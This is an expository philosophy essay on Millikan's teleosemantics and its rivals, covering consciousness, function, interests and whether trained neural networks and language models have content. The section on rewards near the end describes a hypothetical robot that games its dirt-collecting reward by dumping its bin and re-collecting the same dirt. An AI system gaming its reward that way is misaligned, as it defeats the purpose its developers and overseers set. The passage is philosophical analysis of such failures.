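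On Millikan's theory, whether a brain in a vat has beliefs depends on its history. If a surgeon took the brain from an adult and put it in a vat, it would keep the functions it got from evolution and learning, so it could still have false beliefs about beaches. Like Swampman's, a brain that formed by chance would have no beliefs. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau replies more generally that conscious states do represent things, but not because of their conscious properties. He says a state with the same conscious properties could have represented something else or nothing.

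This reply is hard to accept for perception. If a chance duplicate of you has your experiences, it seems to the duplicate that there is a red pen on the table, and that already sounds like an experience with content. Millikan would have to say that the experience only resembles one with content, as fool's gold resembles gold. Her view is easier to accept for thoughts about a particular person or about molybdenum, because how such a thought feels seems a poor guide to what it refers to.

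Defenders of the phenomenal theory also find it mysterious how standing in some relation to a thing could bring it before the mind, but they find it inconceivable that someone could have a reddish experience without representing red. Millikan would reject conceivability as a test, as she rejects imaginary counterexamples in general. Her answer removes an objection, but the case for her theory still has to come from how well it explains error and success.

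### Rabbits, parts of rabbits and sums

Another argument aims to show that only experience could give our thoughts their definite contents. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as ears and legs still attached to the animal. It seems obvious that we think about rabbits, not undetached rabbit parts. But according to this argument, a Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth couldn't tell which we were thinking about.

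In Saul Kripke's example, "quus" is an operation that gives the same results as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. So 20 quus 30 is 50, but 60 quus 10 is 5. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all her past sums fit both operations. It is hard to say what makes it true that she meant plus rather than quus.

Defenders of the phenomenal theory answer that thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about rabbit parts. This requires thoughts to have a feel of their own, beyond mental pictures and inner speech. Horgan and Tienson give the example "Visiting relatives can be boring", which may be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to visit. They think we can notice a difference in what it is like to understand the sentence each way, even though the words sound the same.

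Angela Mendelovici tries to rule out a difference in mental pictures. A figure with a thousand sides and one with a million sides both look like circles. Someone who mistakenly calls the thousand-sided figure a "megagon" may have the same picture and word in mind as someone thinking about the million-sided one. If their experiences still differ, the difference seems to come from their thoughts. But many philosophers look for this extra feel in their own minds and can't find it. Robert Wilson reports thinking twice that George Bush was president. The first time he had images of a televised speech, and the second time he noticed nothing distinctly Bush-like.

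Even if each thought has its own feel, a difference in feel doesn't explain why one thought is about rabbits and the other about their parts. Adam Pautz, who himself defends a phenomenal theory, objects that if our thoughts have definite contents, and all the physical facts together don't determine them, then whatever does determine them isn't physical. The argument therefore implies that consciousness is not physical, and few people who think it is physical will accept both premises.

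Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, accepts that what selection or learning has favoured is often somewhat indeterminate. But she says this indeterminacy is local, and that most natural purposes and the contents based on them are definite within fairly close limits. Her theory can explain why someone means plus rather than quus, because a Normal explanation contains no more detail than it needs, and a special rule for numbers from 57 upwards would not help explain why earlier sums were useful.

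The rabbit case is harder, because a hunter who catches a rabbit also catches its parts. Millikan could appeal to other uses of the same concept. A farmer who believes she has three rabbits buys three hutches, and this works because there are three rabbits, however many parts they have. A critic could reinterpret "three" as well, but it would then be unclear whether he had found a rival explanation of the farmer's success or only reworded the same one.

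Kriegel also argues from things that don't exist. We can think about Bigfoot, but nobody can stand in a relation to something that isn't there, so thinking about a thing can't consist in being related to it. He suggests that it consists in having a certain kind of experience. Millikan can accept his premises without accepting this suggestion, by giving the answer she gave Brentano. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning* explain that, on her view, "represent" can mean either succeeding in representing something or only having the job of doing so. A thought about Bigfoot represents only in the second sense.

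### Colours and tastes

Mendelovici and David Bourget use the term "tracking theories" for theories that base content on detecting things or corresponding to them, and they include Millikan's. In *Naturalizing intentionality: Tracking theories versus phenomenal intentionality theories*, they set out the objection that such theories assign the wrong contents to experience. For example, the physical property that goes with an object's looking blue is roughly a tendency to reflect certain wavelengths of light in certain proportions, but they think an experience of blue doesn't represent that property.

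One reason is that colours as we see them have a structure that the physical properties lack. Purple looks like a mixture of red and blue, whereas pure blue doesn't look like a mixture of anything, and nothing in the way surfaces reflect light corresponds to this difference. Taste is similar. The sweetener aspartame tastes very different from some molecules with the same atoms arranged differently in space, while chemically very different substances all taste bitter.

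Mendelovici adds that our experiences don't lead us to think or act as if they represented such properties. Someone who sees a particular shade of blue can't infer anything about wavelengths from it, and doesn't usually act as if the object had a complicated reflective property. Some defenders of her view say that colour experience represents simple qualities spread over the surfaces of things, as colours appear to be. David Chalmers calls these "Edenic" colours.

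A common reply is that experience represents the physical property in a special way, or "mode of presentation". Mendelovici and Bourget answer that the mode of presentation alone, not the physical property, then explains how things seem.

Millikan can reject the assumption that a state must reveal the nature of what it represents. Thinking about water never revealed to anyone that it was H2O. On her theory, what colour vision represents depends on what had to be so for creatures to succeed by using it, for example in finding ripe fruit or recognising an object they had seen before. That is some condition of the object's surface, even if it is a messy one. If surfaces don't have Edenic colours, then colour experiences with Edenic contents are always false, and accuracy can't explain why they are so useful.

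This seems a good defence of her account of content, but it doesn't explain why purple looks like a mixture. If that look isn't part of what the experience represents, it must be a feature of the experience itself, and Millikan's theory doesn't explain why experiences have such features. The mismatch argument is therefore a bigger problem for anyone who also wants to explain what experience is like by its content.

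### States that nobody is aware of

John Searle argues that a state can be about something only if it is conscious or is a disposition to have conscious states. He calls this the connection principle. He begins by observing that we always think of a thing in some particular way, which he calls the thought's "aspectual shape". Thinking of Superman is different from thinking of Clark Kent, though they are the same man. Searle then argues that no facts about neurons, behaviour or surroundings could settle a state's aspectual shape, and that only consciousness could. On his view, an unconscious belief can have an aspectual shape only because it would produce a conscious thought with that shape.

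Robert Van Gulick replies that Searle has built consciousness into the notion of aspectual shape. If the notion means only that we can think of one thing in two ways, Millikan's unicepts can explain it, as they explain Fred's two beliefs about his neighbour. This explanation doesn't require the unicepts to be conscious.

Searle's conclusion also conflicts with much of cognitive science. Researchers appeal to inner representations of grammar that nobody can bring to mind to explain how people understand sentences, and to visual processing that doesn't produce conscious seeing to explain part of how people reach for things. Piccinini, in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, calls the phenomenal theory a "nonstarter" as a general account, because so much intentionality is unconscious. He recommends explaining the unconscious kind first and bringing in consciousness where we need it.

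Defenders have three sorts of reply, which they sometimes combine:

- The unconscious state isn't really about anything. Searle says this about most unconscious states in cognitive science. Mendelovici agrees, but adds that scientists may still find it useful to treat such states as if they had content.
- The state is conscious after all, although we aren't aware of it. Bourget and David Pitt think this may be true of some unconscious processes.
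- The state borrows its content from conscious states, as a sleeper's beliefs might from her disposition to have conscious thoughts.

The last reply seems the most natural for ordinary beliefs, but Christopher Peacocke objects that dispositions to have conscious thoughts don't always match what someone believes. For example, a man might sincerely deny being sexist and have only non-sexist conscious thoughts, yet treat women badly. We might well say that he has sexist beliefs.

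Kriegel's version of this reply covers both the man's beliefs and the brain's unconscious processing. He says an unconscious state has whatever content a perfectly rational interpreter who knew all the other facts would be disposed to give it. But the interpreter would need some reason to choose one content over another. If she went by what the state had helped the creature's ancestors do, Millikan's facts would determine the content, and it would be unclear why the interpreter's experiences were needed.

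Mendelovici and Bourget give a different answer in the discussion below Piccinini's article. They distinguish the kind of representation the brain sciences use from the aboutness we notice in ourselves when we think that two and two make four. They say the two might turn out to be the same, but that this needs an argument. Showing that both allow for error isn't enough, because they think states without any real aboutness can allow for it too.

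This reply makes the phenomenal theory easier to defend but narrower. If scientists can explain perception, grammar and bee dances with a kind of representation that doesn't need experience, Millikan has most of what she wanted. The remaining disagreement is about whether human thought involves more than that kind of representation.

### Purposes that people are aware of

According to Metapsychology's review of *Varieties of Meaning*, Millikan rejects any division in principle between real purposes and merely biological ones. For example, when a doctor puts drops in a patient's eye, the patient intends not to blink, but the reflex may close the eye anyway. The intention is for keeping the eye open, while the reflex is for keeping things out of it, and on her view both of these conflicting purposes are real.

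Millikan said in 1989 that conscious intentions have proper functions that coincide with their conscious contents. Suppose a woman intends to post a letter. The mechanisms that produced her intention have the function of producing states that guide people towards goals by representing those goals. Her intention represents a posted letter, so it has the derived function of getting the letter posted. Random House, the publisher, writes in its summary of the book that intentions "possess the purposes that they represent".

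Awareness plays no part in this explanation. The lecture notes on *Varieties of Meaning* give the example of breathing, which has the same purpose whether or not we notice it. Learning why people evolved a taste for sweet food needn't change the taste or its purpose either. An intention differs from breathing because it has its particular purpose only by representing a goal. But for Millikan, that purpose depends on the representation, and whether the person also experiences it is a separate question.

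In *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, Subrena Smith (2020) accepts that intentions plausibly have proper functions but denies that these functions are the only reason intentions are purposeful. She uses biologists' distinction between proximate explanations of how something works now and ultimate explanations of why it evolved. In her view, a person's intentions are purposeful in the proximate sense, while the brain mechanisms behind them are purposeful in the ultimate sense.

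Smith is right that we explain a walk to the postbox by the woman's intention, not by her ancestors. Millikan could agree, since she is trying to explain what makes the intention a purpose, not how we usually explain the walk. They would disagree more sharply about Swampman. If he feels an itch and scratches it, he appears to have a purpose in the proximate sense, but Millikan says his scratching has no purpose.

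### What neither theory explains

Millikan explains what a conscious intention is for, but neither she nor Cummins explains why there is something it is like to have one. Neither offers a theory of experience, and the theories of function and representation in their main works don't depend on anything having experiences.

Leaving consciousness out commits Cummins only to his starting assumption that thinking is a fairly self-contained subject. He need not deny that experience exists or say that it is a computation. He could even accept that ordinary beliefs need experience, because he doesn't claim that his account of representation covers them. A defender of the phenomenal theory could therefore accept everything he says about adding machines and deny only that their displays are about anything in the way a thought is.

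Fred Dretske tried to explain experience in terms of functions. In a 1995 book, he combined his view that representations have the function of indicating things with the view that experiences are representations. On this approach, what it is like to see red depends on what the visual state represents, which in turn depends on the state's function. Philosophers call theories of this type representationalist. Dretske's theory derives experience from aboutness, which is the reverse of the phenomenal theory.

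If it worked, it would fill the gap that Millikan leaves, but it faces problems that she can avoid. One is Pautz's argument about tastes, which he originally aimed at theories like Dretske's. These theories have to explain why similar chemicals taste so different. Swampman also becomes a more serious problem. If experience is a kind of representation and representation needs a history, Swampman has no experiences when he first walks out of the swamp. Many people who would accept that he has no beliefs about Davidson's friends will find it much harder to accept that he feels no pain when he stubs his toe.

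### Whether having a purpose gives a thing interests

The philosopher William Robinson imagined a robot called Frp that can fetch a prescription. It finds a map, takes the right buses, pays the pharmacist and comes home. Robinson doesn't think content requires consciousness, and he allows that Frp's words stand for things. Yet he says there is a sense in which its actions "have no point for it". If he is right, something can have purposes and meaningful states even if their success doesn't matter to it.

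Some environmental philosophers, called biocentrists, think that having purposes is enough to give a living thing interests. They hold that we should consider the interests of all living things, including trees and fungi that presumably feel nothing. They often argue that a tree's roots have the function of taking in water, so water is good for the tree and drought is bad for it. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, explains that many of them rely on functions that come from selection, as Millikan's do.

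John Basl and Ronald Sandler argue that anyone who accepts this reasoning should apply it to artefacts too. In outline, the argument for plants is that selection has given a plant's parts functions, so the plant has ends, and whatever has ends has a good of its own. But makers also choose the parts of a chef's knife for what they do, such as a curved blade that lets the knife rock back and forth and a sharp edge that makes fine cuts. If selected functions give a plant a good of its own, they seem to give the knife one as well.

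Gary Varner replied that only natural selection can give something interests. This would deny interests to organisms that biologists design and build, even if they live and grow as other organisms do. It also doesn't explain why the type of selection should matter. Paul Taylor replied that a machine's goals come from people, whereas an organism's goals are its own. Basl and Sandler answer that farmers have bred sheep for human use, and breaking a sheep's legs is still bad for the sheep. Similarly, a daughter's ambitions are still her own even if her parents have influenced them.

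Holm (2017), in *Teleology and biocentrism*, challenges Basl and Sandler's reliance on selection and considers a different account, on which a part's function is what it contributes to maintaining the whole system, and thereby itself. Moosavi thinks this faces the same difficulty, because a system can maintain itself without that being good for anyone. Garson's example is panic disorder. A panic attack makes a person watch her body anxiously for signs of another, which makes another more likely. The disorder helps sustain itself, but nobody thinks its mechanisms work for her benefit.

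Moosavi also questions both steps in Basl's reasoning, from functions to ends and from ends to interests. A stick floating down a river may lodge against a rock and create a backwash that holds it there. The backwash helps explain why the stick stays, but holding the stick there isn't one of the stick's ends. This example doesn't affect Millikan's definition, since the stick isn't a copy of earlier sticks. Clay crystals are a better case, because they can replicate and may meet the conditions for natural selection, yet nobody thinks they have interests.

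Something can have an end without being what benefits from it. Eyes are for seeing, but the animal benefits, not the eyes. Moosavi proposes that when we say what a part is for, we already assume that something benefits from its work. People benefit from a knife's sharpness, and the knife wouldn't have a function without any connection to people. A tree would have ends even if there were no people, so the tree itself must benefit from its roots. She thinks this shows that plants have interests without implying that knives do.

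Moosavi's proposal depends on a notion of function that includes value. Millikan's notion doesn't include value, so even the parts of a virus can have proper functions. Moosavi treats the value-based notion as controversial and doesn't try to settle whether biologists need it. The argument for plants loses its support if they don't, and even if they do, it relies on value, which selection alone doesn't provide.

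Basl accepts that artefacts have a good of their own but denies that this good matters morally, and he says the same about plants. He imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy the remaining artefacts before she dies, and thinks she has no duty to spare them. Moosavi replies that she may have no duty because artefacts have no interests. Either way, the example counts against the view that having selected functions is enough to matter morally.

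In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, Basl argues that experience alone isn't enough for psychological interests, which require attitudes such as liking or disliking what one feels. If a machine could see colours but had no reaction to them, we wouldn't harm it by leaving it in the dark. Nor would we harm a creature by giving it the sensation we call pain if it were unable to mind that sensation.

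### Desires without experience

If attitudes are what matter, it matters whether something could have them without experiences. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some AI systems have beliefs and desires, and so may have wellbeing even if they aren't conscious. They don't base this on functions in Millikan's sense. In a note, they say that growing may be good for a plant in a sense, but deny that this gives the plant wellbeing.

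Their main example comes from a simulated town called Smallville, whose residents are programs built around a language model. Each resident keeps a written record of its observations, goals and plans, and the model uses this record to generate the resident's next action. One resident started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the others, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party.

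On a widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By that standard, the resident wanted the party. On another familiar theory, one's life goes well to the extent that one's desires come true. Together, the two theories imply that a successful party was good for the resident. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this conclusion is likely enough to take seriously, though they don't claim to have proved it.

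Other writers reach similar conclusions. *Artificial Persons* (2026) reports Ali Ladak's view that an AI system with sufficiently complex preferences and goals may have moral standing whether or not it is conscious. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, lists desires and a reflective kind of agency among the possible grounds for welfare without experience.

The argument depends on its theory of desire. Some philosophers think that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it. On that view, a system that can't feel pleasure has no desires. The phenomenal theory gives a different reason for doubt. If original aboutness requires experience, the resident's written goal is about a party only because people understand the words. Millikan would reject that reason, but she would still ask whether the resident's states had acquired the function of bringing about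 what they represent.

In reply to views that tie desire to experience, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine intelligent aliens visiting the Earth. We could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. This is a good reason to think that desire doesn't require experience. But someone who shares Robinson's doubt about Frp could grant that the aliens have desires and still wonder whether failing to get what they wanted would be bad for them if they felt nothing.

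## Whether training gives a neural network purposes and content

The language model that runs the Smallville residents is a neural network, a program that turns numbers into other numbers by multiplying and adding in many layers. It multiplies by numbers called weights, and a large model can have more than 100 billion of them. Engineers choose a task and a way of scoring performance, and an automatic procedure called training finds weights that score well. The engineers' intentions explain why the network exists, but they often don't know what a given part does. If the parts have purposes, training is a natural place to look for their source.

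### Training and selection

Most networks learn by gradient descent. The weights start at random values. The program gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, and calculates how this error would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next example. If *L* is the error and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step, the new value of a weight *w* is

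*w* − *η* × (the slope of *L* with respect to *w*).

Suppose a network has one weight, *w*, and outputs 2*w*. The right output is 6, and *L* is the squared error, (2*w* − 6)². If *w* is 1, the output is 2 and *L* is 16. The slope of *L* is 4(2*w* − 6), or −16, so a step with *η* = 0.05 raises the weight to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and *L* has fallen to 5.76. After more steps the weight settles near 3. A language model learns from text in the same way. It learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and each step makes the token that came next in the text more probable in that context.

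Millikan's definition of a proper function requires copying. Each training step carries over the weights from the previous step with small changes, much as offspring inherit genes with a few mutations. But the program usually overwrites the old weights, so training changes a single network instead of producing offspring from a parent. This difference may not matter much, because it would be odd if a network's purposes depended on where in memory the program stored the new weights.

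Millikan's requirement of competition is harder to meet, because there must be actual rivals that did worse. In the example, the program never ran a network with a weight of 0.9 or 1.1. It calculated from the slope that a larger weight would do better. The only actual rivals in gradient descent are earlier versions of the same network. The version with a weight of 1 did worse than the version with a weight of 3, but the program had already replaced it before trying 3. Engineers can also train by running many slightly different networks and copying the best, which fits Millikan's definition easily.

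So a weight's success can explain why it stays at its value, but not how it first got there. If something moves the weight away from 3, the outputs get worse and the next few steps push it back. It therefore stays near 3 because the network gives the right answer there. But staying the same isn't enough to give a weight a function. If a weight makes no difference to the output, its slope is zero and the basic procedure leaves it where it started. Like a freckle, such a weight lasts without doing anything that helps it last.

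On Millikan's theory, content also requires a consumer, a system that uses the representation. Each layer of a network uses the output of the layer before, and training adjusts all the layers together, so they become adapted to one another, as dancing bees and the bees that watch them are. The final output has other consumers, such as the scoring program during training and the people who later read the text. Much of the disagreement about what networks represent comes from choosing different consumers.

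### Being kept instead of copied

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops the requirement that a trait be copied to have a function. On his theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that made it spread or last better than others in its population. Brain cells have no offspring, but some outlast others because of how they are connected. An infant may keep using a piercing cry because it brings her father sooner than a softer one.

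An obvious objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet their hardness isn't for resisting erosion. Garson first replied that only members of a population can have functions, and that rocks scattered on a beach aren't a population because they don't affect one another's chances of lasting. Critics then imagined rocks in a tumbler, which do affect one another's chances because they grind one another down. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) therefore requires the members of a population to affect one another's chances by using common resources. This includes two mice running for the same piece of food but excludes the rocks in the tumbler.

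Parts of a network come fairly close to passing this test. Suppose the tiny network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and outputs 2(*a* + *b*). The right output is still 6, so the weights have to add up to 3. The slope for each is 4(2(*a* + *b*) − 6), which shrinks as the error shrinks. If *a* has already supplied nearly all of the 3, training will hardly change *b*. The error is like a limited supply of food that one part can use up before another gets any. The comparison isn't exact, because *b* loses only a chance to grow and still exists at its old value. Garson's account fits training better than Millikan's short definition does, but it would still have to be broadened somewhat to cover it.

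Garson reports that Brandon Conley thinks the broader account is unnecessary because Millikan's derived functions already cover such cases. A connection between brain cells can derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. Likewise, a network's weights could derive theirs from the training procedure, whose function is to find weights that reduce the error. But the procedure has this function because programmers gave it one, so the functions of the weights would depend on human thoughts. On Garson's account, they need not depend on human thoughts, even though people chose the scoring rule. Similarly, a peacock's tail is for attracting peahens because peahens' choices preserved such tails, and this would be true even if no one had ever thought about what tails are for.

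### Copies of a finished network

When training ends, developers save the weights in a file and copy it to many computers. This is literal copying, and versions of the network also compete, because developers discard those that do badly. If developers keep copying a version because it answers questions well, the later copies exist partly because the earlier ones answered questions. Answering questions is then a proper function of the copies by Millikan's short definition, whatever we decide about gradient descent. But copying a file copies both its useful and its idle weights, so we can learn from this history what the whole network is for, but not what each part is for.

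Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe "Swamp LLM", a network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained large language model (LLM). It would produce the same text as the trained model, but they hold that its states would be about nothing, because no learning had given those states functions. They add that even brief further training would begin to change this.

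Copying might also give a network a purpose. If an engineer finds that the lucky file answers questions well and makes more copies for that reason, then on Millikan's definition the new copies have a purpose that the original lacks, even though they contain exactly the same numbers. Her theory already gives the same strange result for hearts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine two networks that happen to have the same weights. The first has learned only to predict text, while people trained the second further by rating its answers. In their view, the first has whatever content learning to predict text can provide, but none of the content that the ratings gave the second. If content depends on functions of this kind, we can't tell what content a network has from its weights alone.

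### A worked case: Word2Vec

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies Millikan's theory in detail to Word2Vec, an algorithm that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. Word2Vec is a good place to start because, as Umeå University's announcement of a talk on the subject explains, it is relatively simple and lacks the later additions that make language models hard to analyse. It assigns each word a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding, and adjusts these numbers until they predict well which words occur near each other.

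Each word has one vector, **v**, for when it is the target and another, **u**, for when it is part of the context. According to *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), the probability that a context word *c* occurs near a target word *t* depends on the dot product of their vectors, which we get by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In full, the probability is

P(*c* | *t*) = exp(**u**_*c* · **v**_*t*) / Σ_*w* exp(**u**_*w* · **v**_*t*),

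where the sum runs over every word *w* in the vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a text of *T* words, *w*₁ to *w*_*T*, and a window of *m* words on either side, training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

(1/*T*) Σ_*i* Σ_*j* log P(*w*_(*i*+*j*) | *w*_*i*).

Here *i* runs through the positions in the text and *j* runs from −*m* to *m*, leaving out 0. The vectors should give a high probability to the words that appear near each word.

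Suppose there are only three context words, and the vector for "dog" is (2, 1). If "barked" has the context vector (1, 0), "slept" has (0, 1) and "voted" has (1, −2), their dot products with "dog" are 2, 1 and 0. The formula then gives "barked" a probability of about 67 per cent, "slept" 24 per cent and "voted" 9 per cent. Whenever "barked" turns up near "dog" in the text, training moves the vector for "dog" in the direction

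**u**_barked − Σ_*w* P(*w* | dog) **u**_*w*,

which is towards the word that occurred and away from the average of what the vector predicted. These pushes cancel out once the predicted neighbours of "dog" match its actual neighbours on average. So the vector stays where it is because "dog" really does occur in such contexts.

Mallory concludes that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once, and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. The consumer of the vector for "dog" is the part of the program that turns vectors into probabilities. In the past, this part did its job well when the words it favoured occurred near "dog", so by Millikan's rule the vector represents that condition. The vector also directs the consumer, since it leads directly to a higher probability for "barked".

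The vector for "dog" succeeds in the same way as the vector for "dragon", though there are no dragons. An explanation that covers both has to mention what people write but can leave out the animals. This is a reason to doubt that the "dog" vector is about dogs, even though people write "the dog barked" because dogs bark.

Mallory also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's requirement that changes in a representation correspond to changes in what it represents. The best-known evidence comes from Mikolov's work, which found that the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", or

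**v**_king − **v**_man + **v**_woman ≈ **v**_queen.

If embeddings describe contexts, this step presumably corresponds to a change in the neighbouring words, such as fewer uses of "he" and more of "she", rather than to the difference between a man and a woman. Mallory distinguishes the content of a whole embedding from the content of its features, so a feature that seems to mark sex or royalty needs a separate analysis.

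A proof by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, which Grindrod (2024) cites in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, supports his reading. It shows that one form of Word2Vec implicitly measures how strongly two words are associated in the text, as the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. If "barked" is one word in 10,000 overall but one in 100 near "dog", the ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6. A systematic rule therefore connects the vectors with facts about the text, like the rule that connects waggles with distances.

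The vectors' contents may change when the vectors get new consumers. Engineers often reuse Word2Vec's vectors for other tasks, such as sorting favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. If they keep using certain vectors because these sort the reviews correctly, the reviewers' opinions become part of what explains that success. On Millikan's theory, the same numbers could then describe neighbouring words for one program and opinions for another.

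### Facts, text or what people believe

Modern language models usually learn in two stages. In pre-training, they learn to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In fine-tuning, developers train them further on examples of good answers, people's choices between answers, or both. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of the resulting internal states are about the world outside the text, but they don't claim that the models understand anything or have minds.

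Their theory has two requirements, which resemble Shea's. The state must carry information about a thing, and training must have selected it for carrying that information. They think the first requirement is easy to meet. People who write about uranium have usually learned about it through a chain of people going back to someone who handled some, and a language model that learns from their writing extends that chain by one link.

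The second requirement is harder to meet, because a prediction of the next token is right or wrong only about the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière respond that a network's most direct task is to predict tokens, but that by doing this it might also achieve other things, such as describing the world correctly. Suppose developers show judges pairs of answers and ask which is more truthful. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, one answer in a pair might be Canberra and the other Sydney. Training then makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that this selects internal states for tracking the facts, since the facts determine which answer is better.

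They argue more cautiously about pre-training. People can describe one state of affairs in many ways, so a network may need fewer resources to track the state of affairs than to memorise all the descriptions. A network that tracks the state of affairs could acquire states whose function is to track it. They think this is most likely in narrow subjects with fixed rules, such as board games, where experiments have found internal states that match the position of the pieces.

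*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from the same kind of theory but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that after pre-training, a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, as Mallory says of embeddings, and that fine-tuning then redirects those states towards human beliefs as expressed in texts and ratings. Cojocariu (2026) raises a similar objection in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*. He argues that teleosemantics earned its credibility by explaining creatures that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language. In his view, any connection the models have with the world comes second-hand from the human raters.

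The two sides agree that selection gives a state its content. They disagree about whether the facts help explain why training kept the state, or whether only the text and judgements between the facts and the network do. Suppose judges compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one false one, and have false beliefs about 10 of the topics. A state that makes the network match the facts will win 90 comparisons, while one that makes it match the judges' beliefs will win all 100. Millikan's rule is to choose the least detailed explanation that covers most of the successes. The judges' beliefs cover more of them than the facts do, and the explanation doesn't need to include how the judges formed those beliefs.

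A frog's signal can mean food even though frogs make mistakes, because food kept frogs alive. But approval kept the network's states in place, and it did so equally whether the approved statement was true or false. So for models that learn from ratings, the sceptics seem to have the better argument.

A child can also learn the word "dog" from her parents' approval, but her thoughts are about dogs, not her parents' beliefs. Millikan's theory can explain this difference by the child's ability to learn from others, which evolved because it gave her ancestors true and useful beliefs about such things as animals and food. A language model has no such ancestors. Its developers do prefer accurate models and may replace judges who are often wrong, so the facts eventually affect the model, but through the developers' choices.

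The sceptics' argument is weaker when no one has to approve the output. Developers also train models to write programs that must pass a test, and whether a program passes doesn't depend on what anyone believes. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots that learn from images, instructions and records of movement together. Some of a robot's states may persist because they help it choose actions that change the world in the intended way. In their view, this history is what matters, and having a camera or a body is not enough by itself. A network that learns only to match pictures with captions may represent nothing beyond what the matching requires.

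They also suggest that the content of a network's states may not match any human concept. A network has a very different history from ours, and it may have come to track whatever was useful for prediction or reward. If so, asking whether a state means "dog" or "the word 'dog'" may be like asking whether a frog's signal means "fly" or "food", when the right answer is something we have no word for.

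### Sentences without thoughts

Grindrod doubts that language models have mental content, and finds it odd to suppose that fine-tuning could provide it. Fine-tuning is a fairly marginal part of training, he says, and isn't what made the models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is different from having content. They seem right, since a frog's states may have content even though the frog can't do much, and a small change in training could introduce a new standard of success without improving performance much.

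Grindrod himself proposes that we ask whether a language model's sentences are meaningful, and answer with a theory of language rather than an account of what goes on inside the model. On Millikan's theory, public words have functions of their own. People go on saying "rain" because it has helped hearers find out about rain. A language model writes "rain" because people wrote it before, so its word is a copy of theirs and inherits the function of theirs, even if the model has no thoughts about rain.

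Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that happens to trace an English sentence while crawling across sand. The ant's line isn't a copy of any sentence, so by Millikan's standard it means nothing. A parrot is a harder case, because its words are copies of human words, yet many people will deny that the parrot means anything by them. Millikan could say that the words have their public meaning even if the parrot doesn't mean anything. A language model does more than a parrot, since it combines words into new sentences by following patterns that readers know how to interpret.

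So Grindrod could accept the sceptics' conclusion about internal states. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" would still be a true sentence about Canberra, because English speakers have given it that meaning, even if every state in the model that wrote it were about text or about what people believe. Grindrod disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly about whether a sentence's meaning depends on the system that produces it.

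### When training rewards the wrong thing

Developers choose a reward because they hope it will produce the behaviour they want, but it can produce other behaviour instead. Suppose engineers want a robot to keep the floor clean and reward it for each piece of dirt it picks up. It learns to empty its bin onto the floor and pick up the same dirt again. Is the robot malfunctioning?

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that those trained by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, a network that labels photographs gets the same next photograph whatever label it gives the current one, and it learns only to give better labels. In reinforcement learning, an output can affect the system's next input. A chess program might learn to give up a knight because doing so tends to lead to a win twenty moves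 later. The program keeps making the sacrifice because of this later effect, which gives the program something like a goal.

In this sense, the goal of the robot's habit of tipping out its bin is to get more dirt to pick up. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* attributes a richer kind of agency only to systems that use a model of their surroundings to predict the results of their actions. If the robot predicts that tipping out the bin will bring more reward, its state comes closer to what Millikan calls an intention, which brings something about by representing it.

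On Millikan's theory, the robot's habit of tipping its bin may also have the function of keeping the floor clean, derived from the intention of the engineers who built and trained the robot for that purpose. The habit performs the function it got from the reward but fails at the one it got from the engineers. If a worn motor later stopped the robot from tipping its bin, the robot would fail at the rewarded function, but the floor might be cleaner. Each failure is a malfunction by only one standard, and the theory does not require either standard to take precedence.

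Garson accepts conflicts of this kind in nature. The brain's reward system evolved to make people pursue things like food and sex, but in someone who takes cocaine, learning can give it the function of making them pursue cocaine. He thinks a theory should allow for such a conflict, since the conflict may help explain what has gone wrong.

A different sort of failure occurs when the reward was right but the surroundings change. Suppose a robot learns to escape mazes in which the exit always has a green door. Its makers then put it in a maze where the green door leads to a cupboard, and it goes to the cupboard. By Millikan's rule, the state that guides the robot means that the exit is in that direction, not just that a green door is, since going to green doors earned rewards because the exit was there. In the new maze the state is false, as is the magnetic pull on a marine bacterium when it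 comes from a bar magnet. Neander would presumably say that the robot detects the green door correctly and that its mistake comes later. On either view, failing in the new maze does not by itself give the robot a new purpose.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to replace etiological functions, which come from a thing's history, with "deployment functions", which a system has because people design, deploy or use it for something. A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has that function, even if it was trained to predict text. The function of a part is whatever it does that helps the system perform its own function.

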